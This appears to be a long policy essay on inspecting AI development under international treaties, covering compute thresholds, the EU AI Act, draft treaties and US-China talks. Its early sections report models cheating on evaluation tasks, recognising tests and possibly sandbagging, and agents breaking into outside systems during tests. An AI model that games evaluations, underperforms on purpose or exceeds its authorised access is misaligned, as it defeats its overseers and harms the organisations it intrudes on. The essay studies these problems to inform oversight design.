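Tests would avoid these problems if they worked well. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

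A treaty with a tier boundary at 100 hours could therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol on either side of it, depending on how cheating is scored. Neither scoring rule is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but a model that finds ways around its instructions may deserve more inspection.

Models can also tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers might want a model to sandbag if a high score meant more inspectors.

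An inspector also has to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code approved by both sides, but they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. According to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities in 2026 are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

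Averaging many benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues do, smooths out the quirks of any one test but also hides differences that might matter to an inspector. Their predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and for Gemini models on one that uses images. In simulations, their method usually detected a sudden doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. An inspectorate could use such a signal to justify asking questions, but hardly to justify an accusation.

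Timing is as serious a problem as accuracy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that one of those models was for internal use only. If inspection had depended on a score taken at release, inspectors would have had no reason to look at the internal model before the harm. A treaty that used tests would need them during training and before any developer connected the model to outside systems.

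### The EU's threshold in use

The EU's AI Act already uses compute as a trigger. Since August 2025, it has presumed that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this deadline can fall before training ends, and that a provider who thinks its model is harmless has to prove it.

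The Act also allows for dangerous models below the compute threshold. Under the text in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, the European Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. This matters because a company can easily stay under the threshold by modifying somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

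On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also ask for access to a model's source code and appoint outside experts to test the model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Euratom had more than 130 inspectors in 2016 for the nuclear industry, which changes much more slowly than AI.

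The EU has found it hard to keep the threshold current. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

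France and Germany want the training compute threshold to rise, while *The Closing Window* says it must fall. They disagree because they have different purposes for it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models, so it has to rise as those models grow. A treaty that aimed to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold each time training became more efficient.

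Suppose the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP. The original figure reflects the technology of late 2023. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026 would match a 2023 model trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁶, or about 9 × 10²⁶ if efficiency improved 6× a year. So the higher threshold would exempt from these duties models more capable than many the law was written to cover. That may be sensible if those models have turned out to be harmless, but their harmlessness can't be judged from the compute figure.

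### Frequency, depth and prompt action

Chip stocks are the best measure for setting how often inspectors visit. Inspectors can count them now, they change slowly, and they limit how fast a party could carry out a forbidden training run. They also reflect a party's capacity for inference. A treaty would still need to recalculate the interval between visits as methods improve, because a run that takes 10,000 chips a month today could take the same chips less than a day in two years.

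A developer's plan for a large training run is the best signal for prompt action because it arrives before the model exists. Before renting out large numbers of chips, compute providers could confirm that the customer had given notice, as the UN board suggests. Inspectors should also come quickly after a serious incident, whatever the model's training compute or test scores.

Test results are suitable for deciding how closely inspectors should examine a model and its safeguards during an inspection. A worrying score should lead to a closer examination, but a reassuring one shouldn't exempt a large developer from inspection, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

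Tests could also be used to adjust a compute threshold, which demands less accuracy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute as the trigger and evaluations to adjust it over time. Each year, inspectors could test a sample of models trained just below the threshold and lower it if those models had reached a capability the treaty was meant to catch. The treaty would have to let a technical body change the threshold. If the parties revised it only at a conference every five years, as they review the NPT, the threshold would be off by a factor of 243 at the slowest of the central estimates, and by nearly 7,800 at 6× a year.

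## How proposed AI treaties would spread inspection

Several groups of researchers have proposed AI treaties in enough detail to show whom inspectors would visit, what would trigger a visit and what duties everyone else would have. Most of the proposals rank parties by compute, either in a training run or at a site, although such thresholds are hard to keep current.

The most complete plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI's technical governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100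 chips would have to be in a registered, constantly monitored facility.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same numbers. It gives control to a new international agency, whereas Scher and colleagues give it to the United States and China.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of checking what chips are doing, but does not draft treaty articles. It considers only developers who use thousands of AI chips for several months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues outline an inspectorate that would monitor many sites remotely and visit only some of them.

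| Plan | Who faces inspection | What brings inspectors | How deeply they look | What the lowest tier owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Constant monitoring, plus challenge inspections that the US and China both approve | Chip use, power and network readings, and the code and data of supervised runs | Nothing, if its runs stay below 10²² FLOP |
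| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The same clusters | Constant monitoring, plus challenge inspections that a majority of a 15-member council approves | Much the same | The same |
| Baker and colleagues | Users of thousands of chips for months | Continuous records from devices, and reports from staff and intelligence agencies | Models, data and code, in confidential form | Nothing |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Top-tier sites, and others that look suspicious | Routine visits, requests from states, and automatic alarms | Remote monitoring first, then visits | Remote monitoring |

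### Sixteen chips or several thousand

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold by working backwards from the ban. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format that makes an H100 about twice as fast. Sixteen H100s would then need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident.

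Baker and colleagues set a far higher threshold for inspection because they worry that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. An agency that kept to their threshold would inspect only the largest clusters and exempt universities and small firms.

That agency could not enforce the MIRI team's ban. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. But Baker and colleagues have other rules in mind, such as a requirement to test whether a frontier model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before its developer releases it widely. Thousands of chips is a more sensible line for a rule about frontier models than for a ban that starts below models developers have already trained. (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.)

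The 16-chip registration threshold would make it very slow to build a large new model in secret, but it wouldn't stop someone from substantially improving an existing one. Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, because 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly published. Sixteen unregistered chips would exceed the 10²³ limit in about 73 days.

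A rule that covers small data centres is also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Intelligence agencies would look for large sites, while each government would use sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians to find small ones within its borders.

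Because a government could sabotage its own search, the MIRI team proposes comparing chip makers' records, foreign intelligence, and reports from whistleblowers, to whom treaty parties would offer asylum. These sources might expose a large secret project, which needs many suppliers and staff. They are less likely to reveal a laboratory with 60 chips in a basement.

Owners of small clusters might have the best reason to resent this plan. A university with 100 chips would probably have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many customers already use rented chips remotely. A university that bought its chips to keep patient records in its own building might disagree.

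### A hospital's training run

Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wants to train a model on medical scans using 5 × 10²² FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in about nine days. The training run falls in the supervised band, and the chips would have to be in a registered facility.

Under the MIRI team's agreement, Brazil would send the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before training started. Staff could examine the data under supervision, without copying it. An American and a Chinese inspector would then have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. The code could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause.

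The hospitals' best hope would be an exemption. The technical body can exempt medical work and self-driving cars, but either the United States or China can veto the exemption. Without one, the hospitals might wait longer for two foreign officials than the nine days the training takes.

If Brazil planned an AI training run for medical research, the new agency proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would review it, and the run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period any number of times, though Brazil could appeal against excessive delay. It would keep what it learned about a lawful run confidential. The technical body in the MIRI team's proposal would instead pass everything to the United States and China, so Brazil would have to show its medical research to the two governments whose companies compete with its own.

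### Who can order an inspection

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops them. Under their proposed agreement, every member of an executive council must approve an inspection, and the council's first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, while other countries would have no vote. A country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year and open each site within 24 hours.

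This gap is serious because a secret American or Chinese project is the violation that would matter most. The MIRI team relies on the two governments to watch each other by other means. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide activity from them. They could also interview scientists and station auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, few enough to keep track of. A scientist's own government could sit in on the interview, though, which might discourage frank answers.

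The proposal justifies the small council on political grounds, arguing that only those two countries are indispensable and that a council of two can change the rules quickly. It also predicts that other governments would join because only members could buy chips. Nuclear suppliers made a similar offer when they sold only to states under full inspection, but this agreement adds the threat that members could sabotage or bomb a project anywhere that seemed to be building superintelligence. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or destroy its registered chips.

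Only the council's members would fund the regular budget, so the states with the most control would bear the heaviest financial burden. That might reduce the resentment a little, although a government that pays nothing also has less claim to a vote.

The book's version puts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on a 15-seat council with ten elected states. Eight votes would be enough to inspect any party, including the United States, and all members would share the costs. This would close the blind spot but probably shift the resentment to the United States and China, because eight other governments could vote to send inspectors to one of their military bases.

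Past practice supports the book's arrangement for a treaty with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an international organisation's staff 47% of the time. They argue that a neutral organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI team's agreement would have worldwide membership but American and Chinese inspectors, so a third country could dismiss an unwelcome finding as serving the two rivals' own interests.

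### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Both drafts also treat sites within a country unequally. Article VII of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have the agency vary its checks according to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues add that a sensitive site might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners.

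The first criterion resembles inspection by hazard. A data centre that used to train frontier models could do the most damage, so it gets the most attention. The second benefits whoever has the most secrets, much as Brazil's screens at Resende hid its centrifuges. An intelligence agency's computers might have nothing to do with AI, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably do so at a site like that.

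Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the provision might hurt the agreement if governments saw it as unfair. They include it because they want proof that the sites are not being used for dangerous AI work, and armed forces may otherwise refuse any monitoring.

Whether automated monitoring could supply that proof is the crux. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could, if governments developed it fully, catch violations without the others:

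- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The first three suit a secret site best because they can work without foreigners entering the building, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat them until engineers make substantial progress. The other three are ready now, though their value is uncertain. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a military project can choose loyal people. Other countries cannot easily check intelligence findings, so smaller members would have to trust the states that collected them.

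Harack and colleagues reached a similar view in their Oxford report. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, so that a method that passed their test should also work between rivals. Their five-year estimate for data-centre rules is close to the two to five years that Scher and colleagues cite for reliable remote monitoring. A drawback of the pessimism is that a government could cite the estimate as a reason to wait. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues call for would reassure only states that had helped build or vet it.

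Until remote monitoring is reliable, lighter access to military sites would mean weaker verification. Both drafts contain a rule that could fix this by requiring operators to switch off their chips, and inspectors to confirm that they stay off, if the checks can't give enough assurance. Enforcing the rule strictly would shut down the data centres that the lighter checks were meant to accommodate, but enforcing it loosely would leave the two states with the most military computing largely unchecked.

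Constant monitoring of ordinary commercial sites has precedents. The MIRI team notes that American regulators place two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat companies cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector present.

### Alarms in place of accusations

The inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would collect power-grid data, chip export records, usage patterns at cloud companies, and any readings operators volunteered. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an inspection, while only top-tier facilities would receive routine visits.

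The approach follows a pattern in the treaty data, where international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Countries with few chips would also have light duties. Their governments would supply some data, and inspectors would hardly ever visit their laboratories.

But the data would cover countries unevenly. Export records don't include chips that a country makes and uses itself, and China has a growing chip industry. A country with private cloud companies and an open electricity market would leave clearer records than one where the state runs both. American firms might therefore be flagged more often than Chinese firms doing the same work, and could fairly complain.

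False alarms would add to the friction. If the network checked 1,000 sites every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, an inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, which has around 100 inspectors, would face about one false alarm a day. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers among the work still to do.

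They also doubt that an inspectorate could hire people with the right expertise. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI laboratory may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years. If an AI inspectorate had similar pay and term limits, the largest companies could employ people who understood the equipment far better than its inspectors.

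### What could begin without a treaty

All of these plans depend on knowing who holds the chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed how close governments are to that by checking whether 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states have counterparts for AI. For each tool, she considered the technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between governments, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

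Krawec gives a low rating, for example, to an inventory of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. This inventory is the counterpart of a nuclear plant's itemised list of material. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by developers about incidents, outside audits and safety tests, since companies already publish some of this. She rates a public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping data high, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

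The low rating does not necessarily count against the treaty drafts, because it measures what could happen at present, while the drafts assume that governments have already created the body that Krawec says is missing. But it does mean that the easiest tools to start with put the burden on companies that choose to be open. A developer that publishes a long safety report gives critics more to examine than a rival that publishes nothing. Public databases have the same bias, because a country with a free press and many researchers reveals more than a closed one. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete and recommends comparing public sources with voluntary disclosures and independent measurements, as the IAEA compares its three streams of information.

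Scher and colleagues also describe how an agreement could grow in stages. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips and research. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the hardware and the location of data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries could volunteer simpler information, such as how many large data centres they have. The two leading states would therefore report the most in the early stages, and other countries would face compulsory duties only after those two had tested the methods on each other.

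### A worked schedule

None of these plans specifies how many days inspectors would spend at each site. The following schedule is only an illustration. It uses the IAEA's formula for plutonium plants, 30 × √E person-days a year, without its minimum and special limits, and measures E in thousands of H100-equivalents. The last column uses the MIRI team's assumptions about chip speed and also assumes that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

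| Registered site | Inspection days a year | Days per 1,000 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 30 | 30 | 12 days |
| 100,000 chips | 300 | 3 | 3 hours |
| 1,000,000 chips | About 950 | About 1 | 17 minutes |

One inspector could visit the smallest site every 12 days, about as long as a forbidden run would take there. Two or three inspectors could be at the largest site every day and still miss a run that lasted 17 minutes, so they would have to rely on meters and logs.

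The schedule also involves less monitoring than the two treaty drafts. Its formula allows 365 person-days a year, enough to keep one inspector on site every day, only at about 148,000 chips or more.

Splitting a site changes the total. Here are a million chips, arranged in four ways:

| Arrangement | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|
| One site | About 950 |
| 10 sites of 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 sites of 1,000 | 30,000 |
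| 62,500 unconnected sites of 16 | 0 |

Dividing a declared site into *n* equal parts multiplies the total inspection days by √*n*, so an operator who wants fewer inspectors should merge sites. This would suit Scher and colleagues, who want chips in a few places where other countries can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Near the registration threshold, however, operators have an incentive to split clusters, because a cluster of 17 chips gets about four days of inspection a year and a cluster of 16 gets none.

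A violator who wanted 1,000 chips would need only 63 buildings with up to 16 chips each, though nobody would scatter a million chips over 62,500 buildings. The MIRI team's agreement forbids splitting clusters to avoid registration, and it counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work on the same job. But inspectors would still have to discover that the 63 small sites were connected, and the schedule gives them no reason to visit any of them.

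Small registered clusters cause a different problem. A thousand universities with 100 chips each would together get about 9,500 days of inspection, ten times as many as a single site with a million chips, although they have a tenth of the computing capacity. Developing countries have made much the same complaint about chemical inspections. If the universities moved their chips into one shared data centre, the total would fall to 300 days.

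A treaty could avoid much of this by applying the formula to each country's registered total and letting inspectors divide the days among its sites. Two countries with a million chips each would then each get about 950 days of inspection, whether they had one data centre or ten. A country that hid 200,000 of its million chips would still get about 850 days, so under-reporting would reduce its inspections only slightly, though the hidden chips would not be inspected at all.

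## Would the leading AI states accept the heaviest inspection?

A treaty that allocated inspections by chip holdings or AI capability would send most of its inspectors to the United States and China, whose governments are best able to refuse them. Letting the strongest states decide how much inspection to accept, as the NPT does, would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to control the most capable systems.

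Other governments also have little to offer in return. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs the kind of protection that helped bring West Germany and Japan into the NPT. Each instead wants restraint from the other.

### Why they might refuse

Sceptics worry most about secrets. An inspector can't carry plutonium out of a store, but anyone who copies a trained model's file has the model. Training methods are even harder to guard, because an engineer can remember them. Some of the computing is also military. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that the Pentagon announced a new command in September to expand its use of AI and drones.

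Even a simple but complete count of China's chips would show Washington where its export controls were failing, so Beijing would be reporting its stock to the government that is trying to limit it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

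American officials see their country's lead in AI as a defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, told CNBC on 20 November that "we must stay ahead", because American laboratories provide the best protection against attacks that use Chinese models. A government that believes this would expect a treaty that slowed its laboratories to make it less secure. The MIRI team concedes that its draft agreement would give up the American lead.

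At the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He might therefore reject a UN inspectorate and still make a deal with Xi. A ban on large training runs would probably destroy too much value for him to accept, since the valuations of AI companies depend partly on the models investors expect them to build.

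### Why they might accept

Supporters of inspection expect fear of the other side to outweigh these objections. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that people need time to develop ways of controlling AI, and that the two countries can create some of that time together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds that verification tools would let both slow down without having to trust each other. Bessent has also raised dangers to both countries, such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

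The two most heavily inspected states would also learn the most from inspecting. Suppose both have agreed to limit training and are deciding whether to admit each other's inspectors. Let p be the chance that the rival would otherwise break the limit in secret, q the chance that inspectors would catch it in time, D the harm from a violation that nobody catches, and S the cost of the secrets the foreign inspectors learn. Mutual inspection is worth accepting if p × q × D is greater than S. With D set at 100, some invented values show how the answer can change:

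| Situation | p | q | Gain | Cost (S) | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival, good inspectors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Rival seems far behind | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Close rival, inspectors easily fooled | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Rival seems far behind, secrets well protected | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

A state confident in its AI lead has less reason to accept inspection than one worried about losing it. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If Washington believes that, it will see little to gain from inspectors in Chinese data centres. It could come to favour inspection if China catches up, or if engineers find ways to check a data centre without exposing its contents.

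The calculation takes for granted that both sides want a limit, and in 2026 neither government had proposed one.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Washington in late September. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but neither government promised to admit inspectors. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which make nearly identical commitments but use different names for the dialogue because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

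Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise would be among the hardest to verify, because an inspector confirming that a person approves each major strike would have to see inside the command systems that both countries guard most closely.

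The incident channel requires much less, but it still needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test would cover an agent that broke into a foreign company's servers without damaging anything, but Chan's probably wouldn't.

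The United States does not yet have the domestic reporting that Triolo describes. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The federal centre that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised testing body. Japan can declare its plutonium to the IAEA because its plant operators already account for it, but neither the United States nor China could make a comparable declaration about AI today.

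Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expects no breakthrough either, but says a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Cold War history fits both opinions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and took another 24 years to sign a treaty that let their inspectors into each other's missile bases. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

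### What the companies promised

American companies have gone further than their government, though only voluntarily. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin note that the accord doesn't require them to tell regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

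Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed deeper access on 12 September. Outside evaluators would work inside a laboratory while it develops a model, with the same access as employees, and test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

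The American monitors at Votkinsk never went inside the missile plant, so employee-level access would be remarkable by the standards of arms control. But the pledges resemble the weapon states' voluntary offers, because the host decides whether to continue them. They also don't help China unless someone shares the results with it. Their main value for a treaty may be practice, since a laboratory that has hosted outsiders for a year will know which parts of its work it needs to shield.

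Even rival American AI companies have struggled to inspect each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

China has no equivalent of the embedded evaluator, since no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. New official guidance, which isn't binding, warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments and asks developers to check safety during training.

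### What the middle powers want

Other governments are asking for something closer to an inspectorate. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

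The statement's signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The leading laboratories are all outside the signatories' countries, so these governments were mostly asking for other countries' companies to be inspected. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of how much inspection they would accept themselves. China has at least called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump rejects global rules altogether.

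India signed nothing and has no part in the two-power dialogue. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that a private channel between Washington and Beijing might reduce misunderstandings between them but "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". It warns that the two could define "incident" and "capability threshold" between themselves and then present the definitions to everyone else.

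Unlike the NPT, an AI treaty could offend India even if it placed very light burdens on the country, because Indians would live with the risks from American and Chinese models without a vote on how to control them. The MIRI team's draft would do almost exactly this. Lighter inspection would not compensate a country that mainly wants to know what inspectors found elsewhere.

India also fears that safety rules could freeze the capability gap between the leading AI states and everyone else. If a treaty stopped training above a fixed amount of compute, the United States and China would keep the models they already had, much as a ban on new plutonium would leave India with a larger stock than Pakistan. The September statement responds to this concern by asking that stronger oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but it doesn't say how to prevent that.

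The United States and China could reach a deal faster than 193 governments could, and the main danger at present lies within their borders. But the two cannot enforce a limit on their own for long. A company can rent chips in another country's data centre, which is why Washington has been tightening its rules on remote access. To know where the chips are, the two governments will eventually need the cooperation of the countries that host them. That gives middle powers some leverage, and The Tribune urges India to use it before the definitions are settled.

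### What could make heavy inspection acceptable

The most obvious trade is reciprocal inspection, in which each leading state would accept foreign inspectors so that it could send its own. This worked under the INF and New START treaties only while both sides wanted it. It has lasted longer between Argentina and Brazil, which had settled their main dispute first. For AI, it would also leave all other states relying on what the two rivals tell them.

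A treaty could give the most inspected states guaranteed seats on its governing council. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar by reserving places on its Executive Council for countries with large chemical industries, since these countries tend to have the most plants to inspect. They have a say in the council's decisions but cannot veto them. The United States and China would probably also demand a veto, which would let each block inspections of itself.

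Access to benefits is a weak incentive for the countries that already have the best AI. It might still work for China, which could declare its chips in return for looser American export controls, much as Iran accepted inspection in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. But the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, so a Chinese negotiator would have reason to doubt that the relief would last. Bessent also says that China has placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best American chip it can buy under licence, because it is building its own. As China's chip industry grows, access to American chips becomes a weaker incentive to accept inspection.

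Protecting secrets looks more promising, because both sides would give up less by accepting inspection. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University commentary by Dong, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. A laboratory could also keep tamper-evident records of which model it ran and what the model did. But like Brazil's screens at Resende, a cryptographic proof would leave inspectors with a blind spot. It can show that a declared training run followed the rules, but not that there was no other run.

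Researchers from both countries have started to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and recommend research on tools that both countries could trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that any practical arrangement would need more testing and talks with the authorities. A joint academic paper doesn't commit either government, but it gives officials on both sides a shared text to start from.

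A treaty could also limit what anyone may do with inspection findings. The largest traders accept the most frequent reviews at the World Trade Organization partly because no one can use a review against them in a dispute. The leading AI states might accept close inspection on similar terms at first, with a technical report to the other side and no automatic penalty. These terms would suit a period when both sides are learning the inspection methods, but would be a poor way to enforce a ban.

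No single trade looks sufficient. Reciprocity combined with strong protection for secrets seems most likely to persuade the United States and China, while seats and access to benefits matter more for bringing in other states.

### What to watch for

More statements about human control of AI would tell an observer very little, because they cost nothing. These developments would cost a government or company something:

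- The United States passes a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents to the government, or China gives one agency the job of testing frontier models.
- The two governments publish a definition of an AI incident, and then one of them uses the channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own.
- American and Chinese engineers test verification equipment on the same machines. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures (IFP).
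- One of the two lets the other's experts count the chips in a single civilian data centre, even once.
- An outside evaluator at an American laboratory reports something that delays a valuable product, and the laboratory keeps the evaluator.
- Washington or Beijing endorses the September statement, or invites other governments to observe its dialogue with the other.

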